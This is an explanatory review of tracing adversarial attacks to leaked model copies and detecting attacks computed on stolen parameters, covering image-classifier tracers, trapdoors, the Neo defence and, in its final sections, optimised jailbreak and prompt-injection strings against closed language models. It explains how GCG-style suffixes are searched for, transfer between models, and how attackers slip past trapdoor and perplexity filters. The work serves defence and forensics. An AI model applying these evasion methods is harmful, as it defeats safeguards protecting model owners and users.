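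Cheng, Min and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example*, instead mark each copy by having it blank out its own secret set of pixels before processing an image. *Identification of Collusive Adversaries from a Single Adversarial Example* (Hu, Cheng and Dou, 2024), a student project that builds on this method, explains how the tracing works. A blanked pixel cannot affect the output, so its gradient is zero and the attack should leave it nearly unchanged. If $B_j$ is the set of pixels that copy $j$ blanks out, the owner computes an "innocence score"

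$$s_j = \frac{1}{|B_j|} \sum_{i \in B_j} |\delta_i|$$

and names the copy with the lowest score. This requires the original image, since the owner has to know the perturbation $\delta$, but Cheng and colleagues also developed a version that does without it. There are far more ways to choose pixels than to order ten outputs, so the number of available marks is less of a constraint. The owner still has to fine-tune the first layers of each copy to work with its mask.

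### Holders who work together

Several holders can pool their copies, or one attacker can buy several under different names. Fang and colleagues simulated two holders who looked for images that fooled both of their copies. Tracing accuracy fell from 98.0% to 50.0%, because the two tracers pulled the attack in different directions and it concentrated on the classifier that the copies share. The paper does not define a correct answer when there are two sources. If naming either one counts, a random guess among the six copies in the test would be right a third of the time.

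Accuracy returned to 97.5% when they also gave each copy a different main classifier, trained so that its gradients pointed in different directions from the others'. But the owner then has to train a classifier for every customer, which the tracer was supposed to avoid. They tested this remedy only with two colluders and the Boundary Attack.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues assumed that the colluders had reconstructed their copies well enough to compute gradients. The colluders averaged the outputs of their copies, which weakened the individual components, and kept only images that fooled every copy they held. Their success against a new copy rose roughly in line with the number of copies.

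Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023), in *Adaptive Attractors*, tried to stop this rise by varying the weight of the added component from image to image. The weight is high when the scores of the top two classes are nearly equal or far apart, and low in between. When the scores are far apart, a large weight can mislead an attacker without changing the answer. Because the weight varies, an attack that moves step by step faces a surface that keeps changing. The attack success rate against a new copy levelled off at about 15%, even when attackers pooled 40 copies. Ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.1%, slightly better than with a fixed weight.

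A collusive version of the Boundary Attack could not handle many copies, and tests with up to ten did not show whether its success was levelling off or still rising slowly. Zhang, Fang and Chang measured whether the attacks worked, but not whether an owner could trace them. They also found that successful attacks mainly changed the copy-specific component, and that this hardly differed whether the attacker used one copy or eight. Their design might therefore preserve a readable mark under collusion, which would be worth testing.

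Collusion also damages the pixel masks. If two attackers average their images, the perturbation is reliably small only where both copies blank out the same pixels. Hu and colleagues choose the masks so that every group of colluders, up to some maximum size, has a different overlap. The owner can then compare the perturbation with the overlap for each possible group. With 100 customers and three colluders, there are 161,700 groups to check, and the method assumes the owner knows there are three colluders.

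### Removing the mark or framing another holder

Fang and colleagues assume that a malicious buyer cannot read the parameters of their own copy. Someone who can read them can easily ignore the tracer, which is a separate branch, and attack the main classifier $C$ alone. If $C$ then prefers the wrong class by more than 0.3, the tracers cannot reverse the result, and the image fools every copy that shares $C$, even if it carries no tracer's mark. The system is therefore weakest against attackers who can read the parameters, the ones theft investigators most want to find. Marks that training spreads through the network, as in *Sitatapatra*, should be harder to remove, but Shumailov and colleagues did not test an attacker who tried to remove them.

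The same access makes framing possible. All the tracers are one network with its outputs reordered, so a thief who copies one could try other orders and build an attack that gives some other copy the highest tracing score. To frame a particular customer, the thief would also have to know which order that customer received, but framing a random innocent customer might be enough to avoid suspicion.

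With the pixel masks, an attacker who discovers which pixels are blanked in their own copy can add noise to those pixels. The noise has no effect on the attacker's copy, but it raises the score that would have identified the attacker, so some other customer will have the lowest score. To choose which customer is blamed, the attacker must know that customer's mask.

None of these studies tested whether someone could forge a trace to frame an innocent customer. The closest evidence concerns ownership disputes. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) examines how a dishonest accuser could use transferable adversarial examples to claim that an independently built model is a stolen copy. Before accusing a customer based on a trace, an owner should have someone try to forge one.

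Later research has mostly addressed other problems. *NeuroTrace* (2026) uses a record of the model's internal activity to detect adversarial inputs, mainly in offline investigations, but does not trace them to a copy. *IrisFP* (2026) and *DeepTracer* (2025) look for marks in a suspect model. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024) varies the model over time, replacing a breached version with a new one. The main measurements of how well an attack can be traced to a holder's copy still seem to date from 2019 to 2023, and all of them are on image classifiers.

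### When a traced copy points to a leak

A trace identifies which copy the attacker used, but not how they used it. In the tests by Fang and colleagues, the attacker only sent queries to the copy and saw labels, so even a perfect trace would not be evidence that anyone had read the parameters. What a trace suggests about a leak depends on who should have had the copy and what the logs show.

| Copy named by the trace | Other evidence | Most likely explanation |
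|---|---|---|
| A customer's copy | The customer's account sent many similar queries | The customer, or somebody using the account, attacked it with black-box access |
| A customer's copy, running on the owner's servers | Complete logs show no such queries | Somebody used the parameters, or a close reconstruction of them |
| A customer's copy, running on a device | The customer was demonstrably not involved | Somebody else had the device or its contents |
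| A copy that the owner never released | No authorised tests explain the attack | Somebody reached an internal system or copied the file |

Tracing adds most to the query logs in the second case. A missing query trail alone cannot rule out that the attacker used a public surrogate, but a reliable mark would make that much less likely, since a public surrogate has never contained the customer's tracer or mask. A surrogate trained on the customer copy's answers might still have learned the mark, but nobody has tested this.

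As a precaution, an owner can mark the copy in internal storage differently from every released copy. An attack traced to the internal copy then cannot have come from a customer's normal access. The trace would still not show whether the attacker was an outsider or an employee, or whether they copied the file or queried an internal test server.

The owner also needs a way to conclude that an attack came from none of the copies. The method of Fang and colleagues always names the copy with the highest score, even if the attacker used an unrelated model. They did, however, compare the scores of source copies with those of other copies. At the best threshold, the share of source scores above it exceeded the share of other scores above it by 81 to 93 percentage points, depending on the network and dataset. If this gap is $D$, at most $1-D$ of the other scores can lie above the threshold, so the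 likelihood ratio for a score above it is at least

$$\frac{1}{1-D}$$

For the best case, $D = 0.925$, this is about 13. For the worst, $D = 0.807$, it is about 5.

Suppose an owner checks only the unreleased copy, and 1 attack in 1,000 comes from it. One image above the threshold raises the probability that the attack came from that copy to about 1.3% at best. Three images would raise it to about 70% if their errors were independent. But the images probably come from the same attacker and the same method, so a false alarm on one could recur on the others. The false-alarm rate was also measured on attacks made with other marked copies, not with public surrogates. Before relying on an unreleased copy to detect leaks, an owner should test it on attacks made with the best public surrogates and count how often they exceed the threshold.

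## Neo: recognising attacks computed on a leaked version

The tracers in customers' copies work by attracting the attack. An owner with a single model can plant something similar in it to recognise attacks computed on that model. Several of the Blacklight researchers first tried this with a defence called trapdoors, and later built Neo, a system for owners who know their model has leaked.

### Trapdoors

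In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) planted weaknesses in image classifiers. To protect one label, they blended a small, faint pattern of pixels into training pictures of other things and trained the model to give those pictures the protected label. Adding the pattern to almost any picture then became a shortcut to that label. An attacker who searches for a small change with the same effect will probably end up near this shortcut.

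The attack need not reproduce the pattern itself. The defender looks at the activations $g(x)$ just before the model's output, and records their average over many pictures that contain the pattern $\Delta$. This average is the trapdoor's signature $S_\Delta$. The defender flags an input if its activations point in nearly the same direction:

$$\cos\big(g(x),\, S_\Delta\big) > \phi$$

With a trapdoor for every label, the detector flagged 94% to 100% of attacks, depending on the attack method and the classifier, with a false-positive rate of 5%. One of the four classifiers recognised 1,283 people's faces, so it had 1,283 trapdoors. The trapdoors reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by about one percentage point at most.

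A detection suggests that somebody computed the attack using this particular model, either directly or through its outputs, but it does not show that the attacker had the parameters. The detector also flagged at least 96% of attacks by SPSA, a method that needs only the model's outputs. When Shan and colleagues trained a surrogate on a protected model's outputs, the surrogate inherited the trapdoor, and the detector flagged more than 95% of the attacks computed on it.

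Carlini broke the basic version of the defence in two and a half hours (*A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, 2020). The detector caught none of his attacks, even when set to flag 10% of ordinary images. Shan and colleagues responded by comparing only a random 5% of the activations and planting several trapdoors per label, which cut the success of such attacks on MNIST to roughly 40%. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues then broke the randomised version too (*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, 2021). On CIFAR-10, nearly all of their attacks succeeded undetected when the detector was set to flag 5% of ordinary images, and over 90% did when it was set to flag half.

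Both attacks assume that the attacker has the model and knows how the detector works. A thief is well placed to mount them, since the trapdoors are in the stolen file and the thief can test attacks on them offline. Neo avoids this weakness by checking each input against a version of the model that the thief has not seen.

### How Neo compares two versions

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Post-breach Recovery*, describe a procedure that starts before the leak:

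1. The owner trains the first version on the normal training data plus some hidden data, which are images unrelated to the task. Each label gets its own family of hidden images. In the experiments these were synthetic faces, so a CIFAR-10 classifier might learn to label one family of faces "cat" and another "truck".
2. On discovering a leak, the owner retires this version and deploys a second one. It has the same architecture and the same normal training data, but different hidden images.
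3. The owner keeps the leaked version for comparison and runs every incoming image through both.
4. If the image fits the leaked version much better than the new one, the owner rejects it.

The hidden images barely affect how a version treats ordinary pictures, but they change how it responds to unusual ones. An attack computed on the leaked version produces an input on which that version's loss is especially low. The new version may still give that input the wrong label, but usually with a higher loss.

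The owner also trains each version to represent the hidden and ordinary images of a class with the same internal features. Otherwise a thief could limit the attack to the features used for the real task, which all versions share.

For an input $x$, let $y$ be the label that the new version $F_{i+1}$ gives it, and let $F_1, \dots, F_i$ be the leaked versions. Neo computes

$$\Delta_{\max}(x) = \max_{j \le i}\;\Big[\ell\big(F_{i+1}(x), y\big) - \ell\big(F_j(x), y\big)\Big]$$

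and flags the input if the result reaches a threshold $T_{i+1}$. To set the threshold, the owner computes $\Delta_{\max}$ for a set of ordinary images and picks the value that only the permitted share of them exceeds, such as 5%.

The loss $\ell$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that a version gives to $y$. With one leaked version, the difference is therefore

$$\ln \frac{p_{\text{leaked}}(y)}{p_{\text{new}}(y)}$$

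The following example uses invented probabilities and a threshold of 0.3.

| Input | Label from the new version | Probability, new version | Probability, leaked version | Loss difference | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photo of a cat | Cat | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 | No |
| Cat photo altered on the leaked version | Dog | 0.60 | 0.999 | 0.51 | Yes |
| Cat photo altered on an unrelated surrogate | Dog | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.09 | No |
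| Cat photo altered on the leaked version, but the attack fails on the new one | Cat | 0.70 | 0.001 | −6.55 | No |

The two successful attacks produce the same result on the new version, so only the leaked version's output distinguishes them. Neo lets the failed attack through because the new version labels it correctly. An owner who wants to find such attempts can look for inputs that the two versions label differently.

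The formula also shows that an attack could escape if it makes the new version confident in the wrong label. The leaked version cannot give a label a probability above 1, so the difference is at most $-\ln p_{\text{new}}(y)$. If the new version is 80% sure of the wrong label, the difference is at most 0.22, and the filter in this example misses the attack.

Attacks on CIFAR-10 usually did not get that far. Shan and colleagues report a loss difference of 1.62 for PGD after one leak. If they used the plain logarithmic loss, the new version typically gave the wrong label a probability of 20% or less, which is close to the 10% of an even split among ten classes. Simply flagging inputs on which the new version has low confidence might therefore catch many of these attacks, and would be a natural control experiment.

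### The lower bound

Shan and colleagues prove that the loss difference must be large under simplified conditions. Near the attacked image $x'$, they treat the leaked version $F$ and the new version $G$ as straight lines with the same slope:

$$F(x') = ax' + b_F, \qquad G(x') = ax' + b_G, \qquad d = b_G - b_F > 0$$

They also use a squared loss instead of the logarithmic one. Suppose $F$ misses the attacker's target value by $r$. Then $G$ misses it by $r - d$, and the loss difference is

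$$(r-d)^2 - r^2 = d\,(d - 2r)$$

The attacker has worked on $F$ until the loss there is at most some small $\gamma$, so $r$ lies between $-\sqrt\gamma$ and $\sqrt\gamma$. The difference is therefore at least $d(d - 2\sqrt\gamma)$. If every value of $r$ in this range is equally likely, the difference exceeds

$$T = d\,\big(d + 2\sqrt\gamma - 4p\sqrt\gamma\big)$$

with probability $p$. The bound increases as the versions move further apart.

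For example, take $\sqrt\gamma = 1$ and $d = 4$, and suppose an attack works on $G$ as long as it misses the target by no more than 5. Every attack then works on both versions, and the loss difference is always at least 8. With $p = 0.95$, the formula gives 8.8.

An attacker can lower this bound by accepting a worse fit to the leaked version. With $\sqrt\gamma = 2$, the smallest possible difference is 0, so some attacks escape the filter. But $G$ then misses the target by 2 to 6, and a quarter of the attacks fail. Most attempts to evade Neo involve this trade-off.

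The same numbers show that the theorem contains an error. It states that no attack works on $G$ once $d$ exceeds the difference between the two permitted misses, $5 - 2 = 3$. Here $d$ is 4, yet three quarters of the attacks still work. They all fail only once $d$ exceeds the sum, 7. This error does not affect the lower bound, but the bound applies to straight lines and a squared loss, so the evidence that Neo works on deep networks has to come from experiments.

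### Detection rates and repeated leaks

Shan and colleagues trained 100 versions of a model for each of four tasks: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, the 1,283 faces, and seven types of skin cancer. Medical images are a good test case because an owner cannot easily collect new ones. The skin-cancer set, for example, has about 10,000 images and took 20 years to assemble. The versions' accuracy on ordinary images was at most 0.7 percentage points below a standard model's.

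The tests used three attacks that need gradients: PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and EAD, a variant of Carlini and Wagner's that measures the size of the perturbation differently. Without the filter, attacks computed on leaked versions still succeeded against the next version 86.6% of the time on average. Changing the hidden data therefore gives little protection by itself, so Neo depends on its filter.

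In the table, an owner has survived a leak if attacks computed jointly on all the leaked versions succeed no more than 20% of the time against the next version and its filter. The false-positive rate is 5% throughout.

| Task | Attacks flagged after one leak | Leaks survived, PGD | Leaks survived, Carlini and Wagner | Leaks survived, EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.8–99.9% | 7.1 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
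| Skin cancer | 99.6–99.8% | 7.5 | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| Faces | 99.3–99.9% | 7.9 | 10.9 | 10.0 |
| ImageNet | 99.5–99.8% | 7.5 | 9.6 | 9.7 |

Another table in the paper gives 9.7 instead of 9.1 for Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10. Either way, Neo did far better than the alternatives. Existing methods for training models that do not share weaknesses, and trapdoors that changed from version to version, survived fewer than two leaks.

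A false-positive rate of 5% is high for a public service. At 1%, the filter still caught at least 98.9% of attacks after a single leak. With no measured false positives, it withstood about four leaks. The 20% limit is also a lenient standard for the defence, because an attacker who succeeds one time in five needs only five attempts on average.

Neo weakens with each leak because an attacker with several versions can look for an image that fools all of them, and such an image is less closely fitted to any one version. On CIFAR-10, the loss difference for PGD fell from 1.62 with one leaked version to 0.60 with seven, at which point the filter caught 81% of attacks. The filter also needs every leaked version on the server, so a thief who first breaks in after several leaks gets all of them. Processing also slows as leaks accumulate. After seven, an ImageNet picture took 91 milliseconds instead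 of 13.

Neo did better against stronger attacks, which is unusual for a defence. A more thorough search on the leaked version produces an attack that fits that version more closely and is therefore easier to recognise.

### Seven attempts to evade the filter

Shan and colleagues then assumed an attacker who has everything on the breached server, knows how Neo works, and has the network that generated the hidden faces. They tried seven kinds of adapted attack, most of them based on PGD.

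| What the attacker does | Result |
|---|---|
| Randomly transforms the image at each step, so that the attack fits the leaked version less closely | Neo survived up to 1.0 fewer leaks |
| Uses a weak attack, or stops before the leaked version is certain of the wrong label | Neo still survived at least 6.2 leaks |
| Moves the image away from the best point by just enough to pass the threshold | Fewer than 36% worked on the new version, and 37% of those evaded the filter |
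| Imitates the internal activations of an ordinary image | Fewer than 32% worked on the new version, and Neo flagged 92% of those |
| Deletes some of the leaked weights and retrains the rest | Neo survived about 5.5 leaks in the worst case |
| Trains a surrogate on the leaked version's answers | Neo survived up to 1.6 fewer leaks |
| Removes the influence of the hidden data and adds new hidden data | Neo survived up to 1.7 fewer leaks |

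Most of these attacks become harder to detect by becoming less effective. In the third row, at most about 13% of the images both worked and escaped the filter. Neo counts as successful under the 20% rule, but up to about one attempt in eight could still get through.

These results are encouraging, but Shan and colleagues designed all seven attacks themselves and expect that stronger ones are possible. Trapdoors also withstood their inventors' own tests, but not a later attack by Carlini. No outside group seems to have published a similar attempt to defeat Neo, so the figures are best read as what a capable attacker achieved without much specialised effort.

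Neo also assumes that the attacker has only about 10% of the original training data. Someone with all of it could train good versions of their own, which need not resemble the leaked one. Neo further assumes that nobody can easily get a very similar model from another source. This is plausible for a proprietary medical classifier, but much less so for a model that a company built by adapting a public one. Neo leaves query-based attacks on the new version to other defences, such as Blacklight.

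The main follow-up, *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, replaces the random choice of hidden data with a search for data that make each new version resist attacks computed jointly on all the earlier ones. It reports better results than Neo on three tasks, both with and without Neo's filter. It also warns that retraining from different starting weights, or with the data in a different order, tends to produce models with the same weaknesses, so an owner who wants distinguishable versions has to make them different deliberately.

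### What a flagged input says about theft

Neo starts working only after the owner learns of a leak. Shan and colleagues expect the owner to learn of it from intrusion-detection warnings, or from logs and forensic evidence of attacks on the model or other parts of the server. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* explicitly assumes that the owner can detect the breach, and suggests that investigators could trace harmful errors back to the compromised model. Neither paper explains how to tell an attack that required the stolen file from one that didn't.

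Neo's results address a question that model parsing left open, whether an attack carries a trace of particular parameters or only of a type of network. The versions for each task have the same architecture and normal training data, yet attacks computed on the leaked version fit it measurably better than they fit the next version. The hidden data can also be very similar. The generating network makes each face from 512 numbers, and each family of faces is centred on its own set of 512 numbers. The filter caught over 98% of attacks once the differences between two centres added up to more than 0.4, out of a possible 512.

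But the false positives in these tests were all ordinary images. To infer theft, an investigator needs to know how often the filter flags attacks computed without the leaked version. The experiments did not measure this, because the leak was already known.

After a confirmed leak, a flagged image is still useful evidence that somebody is using the stolen version. If several versions have leaked at different times, the owner can also check which one the image fits best. A close fit to the third version suggests that the attacker obtained a copy after the owner deployed that version.

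### A second version as an alarm

An owner could try running the comparison before any known leak. Nobody seems to have tested this, so the rest of the argument is an inference from Neo's results. Suppose the owner trains two versions, deploys $A$ and never releases $B$. For each image, $y$ is now the label from the live version $A$, and the owner raises an alarm if

$$\ell\big(B(x), y\big) - \ell\big(A(x), y\big) \ge T$$

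This reverses Neo's arrangement, because the live version is now the one that may have leaked. An attack computed on a stolen copy of $A$ should fit $A$ better than $B$. If it fools $A$ but not $B$, the difference in fit will be even larger, so the alarm would catch attacks that Neo does not need to flag.

Ordinary mistakes would cause more trouble than they do for Neo, because the loss difference is large when $A$ and $B$ confidently disagree about a normal photograph. Two CIFAR-10 versions that are each 91.4% accurate could disagree on as many as 17.2% of images. The owner would have to set a new threshold, and Neo's published detection rates would no longer apply.

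Query-based attacks would also set off the alarm, because they produce an image fitted to $A$. Attacks computed on a surrogate trained on $A$'s answers probably would too. After one leak, Neo flagged over 94.9% of the attacks computed on surrogates trained on the leaked version's answers. A defender would therefore need to check the alarm against complete query logs, and even then could confuse weight theft with model extraction.

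The owner mostly hears about attacks that succeeded, which means they fooled $A$. Among attacks computed on a public surrogate, the reported ones therefore probably fit $A$ better more often than they fit $B$ better. Without this selection, the two should happen about equally often, because the attackers have never had any contact with $A$ or $B$.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 300 images made on a public surrogate fool $A$, and 200 of them also fool $B$. The other 100 will probably set off the alarm. If they all do, and 5% of the 200 do too, the false-alarm rate among successful transfer attacks is 110 in 300, or 37%. An alarm that catches 99% of attacks made with a stolen copy would then have a likelihood ratio of 2.7. An owner who used the 5% false-alarm rate measured on ordinary images would have calculated about 20.

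The real overlap between the images that fool $A$ and those that fool $B$ could be much larger or smaller. Experiments by the same group give little guidance because their results differ widely. In the trapdoor tests, attacks computed on a model without trapdoors produced the intended label on the protected model at most 3% of the time, while Neo's versions shared 86.6% of attacks. Yet both pairs of models differed mainly in some added training data.

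### Many unreleased versions

More unreleased versions would make the test much stronger. Suppose the owner trains $N$ versions in the same way and deploys one at random. An investigator later runs an adversarial image through all of them and checks which has the highest loss on the image's correct label. If the attacker learned nothing from the deployed version, each version is equally likely to have the highest loss, so the deployed one has it with probability $1/N$, however good the attacker's surrogate is.

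The investigator still has to allow for seeing only successful attacks. If a share $s$ of the outsider's attempts fool the live version, then

$$P(\text{live version highest} \mid \text{attack succeeded}) \le \frac{1}{N s}$$

With 20 versions and a success rate of 30%, the false-alarm rate is at most about 17%. With 100 versions, the number trained for each of Neo's tasks, it is at most 3.3%. If the live version nearly always ranks first on a thief's images, the likelihood ratio would then be at least about 30, enough to raise a prior of 1 in 1,000 to roughly 3%. The bound is weak when the success rate is low. At 3%, even 100 versions only guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most about 33%.

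This would work better as a forensic test than as a live alarm. The live version would also come first for about 1% of ordinary images, and running 100 models on every query would take a lot of computation. Checking one suspicious image against 100 ImageNet models would take only 1.3 seconds, at 13 milliseconds per version.

The owner would have to keep the unreleased versions away from the server that runs the live one, because a thief who took them all could look for images that fit every version equally well. This tactic already reduces Neo's detection rate when the thief has seven versions. Before relying on the test, the owner should also compute attacks using the live version's parameters and measure how often that version scores highest. Neo's experiments used the attacker's target label, and using the correct label instead may give a weaker signal.

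## Machine-optimised prompts sent to closed language models

A language model processes a prompt as tokens, which are words and word fragments. An attacker can change a pixel by a single brightness level, but there are no intermediate values between two tokens. To make a machine-optimised prompt, an attacker usually adds a visible string to an ordinary request.

Surrogates are also much easier to get. Anyone can download the parameters of many capable language models. These open models have a lot in common with closed ones, which their owners offer only through an API, because both kinds are trained on similar text by similar methods, and some open models are trained on closed models' answers. When Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues asked the open model OpenChat 3.5 who had made it, its answer identified it as OpenAI's GPT-4. In *TRAP* (2024), they attribute such mistakes to training on other models'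 outputs.

### How the search works

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Its usual purpose is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. The attacker takes a model whose parameters they hold, appends a string $s$ to the request $q$, and tries to minimise

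$$J(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(a_i \mid q, s, a_{<i})$$

Here $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the tokens of the answer the attacker wants, often just an opening that agrees to help, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives each token.

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ different strings of 20 tokens, so nobody can try them all. The attacker uses the gradient to find replacements that might lower the loss. Because the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and replacing a token is a large one, the attacker then has to run the model on many candidates and keep the best. The result usually looks like a jumble of word fragments, code and punctuation. Zou and colleagues ran the search on several open models at once, and some of the strings also worked on closed ones.

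A machine-optimised prompt suggests, but doesn't establish, that somebody had gradients for some model, which need not be the one that received it. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, replaced the gradient's suggestions with random ones and kept the rest of the search the same. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%. Both versions need the model's loss to score every candidate, so the attacker depends more on the loss than on the gradient. Some APIs have exposed the loss to users.

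### How often the strings transfer

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sent 100 harmful requests to several models, with up to 15 tries per request. The table compares plain requests with four attacks they classify as prepared on a surrogate model.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 56% | 7% | 5% |
| GCG | 99% | 15% | 2% |
| AmpleGCG | 98% | 16% | 5% |
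| DSN | 94% | 13% | 2% |
| Adaptive | 100% | 9% | 44% |

The machine-optimised strings almost always worked on GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three models. On GPT-4o, GCG succeeded about twice as often as simply asking, and on Claude Sonnet 4 it did no better than asking. The Adaptive attack reached 44%, which is a reason not to treat low transfer as a general rule.

Hofer and colleagues studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. They optimised strings on Qwen3-4B, kept the cases where the attack worked, and sent those strings to other models.

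| Target | Strings for one task | Strings for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Larger Qwen3 models | 21.7–24.7% | 22.3–36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

A provider should expect far more machine-optimised prompts to transfer to its closed model if it built that model on a public one than if it trained the model from scratch.

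*TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used an attack designed to transfer between models. Strings optimised on three open models succeeded 3% to 11% of the time on GPT-4.1 Mini and 1% to 22% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. If a model accepts images, an attacker can also alter their pixels. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) tests whether altered images can protect exercises from AI cheating. With the best settings, five GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 models gave the answer the alterations were meant to produce 8.7% of the time on average.

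These rates could rise. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) says the field lacked a rigorous analysis of when and why transfer occurs, and uses its own analysis to make attacks more successful. For now, optimised strings seldom transfer to recent closed models, so when one works very well on such a model, the reason is worth investigating.

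### Improbable text

Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

If the model gives every token in a prompt a probability of 1 in 50, the prompt's perplexity is 50. A jumbled string has a much higher perplexity than ordinary prose, but averaging over a long prompt can hide it. For example, if 180 tokens of a 200-token prompt have a perplexity of 30 and the other 20 are jumbled and have a perplexity of 10,000, the whole prompt's perplexity is only about 54. A windowed filter avoids this by scoring short stretches separately.

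Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, found that both kinds of filter caught every GCG prompt and let through every plain harmful request in their test set. However, when Du and colleagues tested three open models, a perplexity filter reduced the number of successful GCG attempts from 106 of 300 to 16, missing about 15% of the successful attacks. The filter stopped none of the 395 successes of two other attacks, AutoDAN and JSAA, which use token probabilities instead of gradients to guide their search.

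How often a perplexity filter raises false alarms depends on what customers send. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), a one-letter typo raises the perplexity of "This film is good" from 137 to 1,045 ("This film is goodd"). *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics could also set off the filter. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey, cites work by Alon and Kamfonas that found a high false-positive rate when perplexity was used alone.

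An attacker can also include perplexity in the search. Jain and colleagues found that even a small weight on perplexity got attacks past the plain filter almost every time. The windowed filter did better. With a window of 10 tokens, it let through 17% to 32% of these attacks, depending on the string's length. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), such attacks had much lower perplexity than natural prompts, so a filter might do better if it also flagged suspiciously predictable text.

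Researchers have thoroughly tested perplexity as a detector of attacks, but it provides little evidence of theft. A thief and a transfer attacker who both run GCG will produce improbable text, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. Readable text doesn't rule out theft either. Hofer and colleagues also tried TAP, in which one language model keeps rewriting the attack and another scores the target's replies. TAP succeeded 44.6% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with 23.0% for GCG, even though GCG had access to the model's parameters. A thief might well prefer to run something like TAP privately on the stolen copy.

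### Success on the closed model alone

A transfer attacker's string should normally work on the surrogate they used. If a string works very well on the closed model but fails on every public one, the attacker probably optimised it on a non-public model, perhaps the closed model itself.

*TRAP* contains the best evidence that strings can be this specific. Gubri and colleagues asked models for a random number and optimised strings to make one model give a number chosen in advance. When the number had four digits, the strings worked 95% to 100% of the time on the three 7-billion-parameter models they were optimised for. Other models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, gave the chosen number at most 0.2% of the time. Strings that worked on one of the 7-billion-parameter models never produced the chosen number on the 13-billion-parameter model from the same family, although both were trained on the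 same data.

Some of this specificity was deliberate. Gubri and colleagues ran the search three times as long as Zou and colleagues had, which tends to reduce transfer, and removed tokens that hinted at the number. Without that filter, other models gave the number in up to 3.82% of cases. The prompts also had to produce one chosen number, whereas a jailbreak can succeed with many different answers.

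Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, found inconsistent transfer among 13 open models. But a closed model can be more vulnerable than the open model the prompts were optimised on, even without a leak. In *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025), GCG strings optimised on Llama-2 succeeded 9% of the time on Llama-2 and 17% of the time on GPT-4. An investigator comparing those rates could wrongly infer that the strings had been optimised on GPT-4.

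*Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) describes a search for paraphrased questions that one target model gets wrong while reference models keep their original answers. The search needs only queries, so attackers can deliberately create this gap between models without access to the target's internals.

A thief's prompts, however, may work just as well on other models as on the stolen one. Strings that Gubri and colleagues optimised on two models at once worked on both more than 80% of the time, so a thief could include a public model with the same vocabulary in the search. Even without this step, attacks strong enough to break a robust model may work on many others. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the 44 attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other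 models. None of the successful attacks on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the most vulnerable models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

Nobody seems to have measured this signal on strings made with and without a closed model's parameters, but invented figures can show how strong it might be. Suppose that 90% of transfer attackers use a public model, that the investigator tests every such model, and that a string still works on its source model 80% of the time. The investigator will find no public model on which the string works in $0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.20 = 28\%$ of transfer attacks. If the same is true of 90% of strings made with stolen parameters, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.28, or about 3.2. Query-based attacks would lower the ratio further unless the logs rule them out.

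Du and colleagues tried to make the fit easier to recognise by fine-tuning open models so that a search for a jailbreak string would drift towards 100 secret "trap" strings. This is similar to how Fang and colleagues planted marks in image classifiers. Of 124 successful jailbreaks, 109 contained trap tokens, but 91 of those came from a single attack method. Across the other four methods, 18 of 33 jailbreaks contained trap tokens, including 4 of 9 for GCG.

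Their rule also counts even one trap token as a trace. If they set that threshold as they describe, at the 80th percentile for ordinary text, up to a fifth of innocent prompts could contain one. Traces also appeared in attacks that used no gradients, so finding one doesn't show that the attacker had the parameters.

### Success at the first attempt

Black-box attackers usually need to experiment, so a string that works the first time anyone sends it looks suspicious. Hofer and colleagues' results give a rough false-alarm rate for this sign. Their figures are averages over individual runs, so a string transferred from another model had less than a 2% chance of working on GPT-5 in any one try.

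A thief's success rate would depend on the model. In *AnchorRep* (2026), GCG with full access to the parameters succeeded on 77% of requests to a Mistral model but only 5% of requests to Llama-3-8B. Meade and colleagues found that models trained on human preferences between answers were extremely hard to jailbreak, even by optimising the string directly on them.

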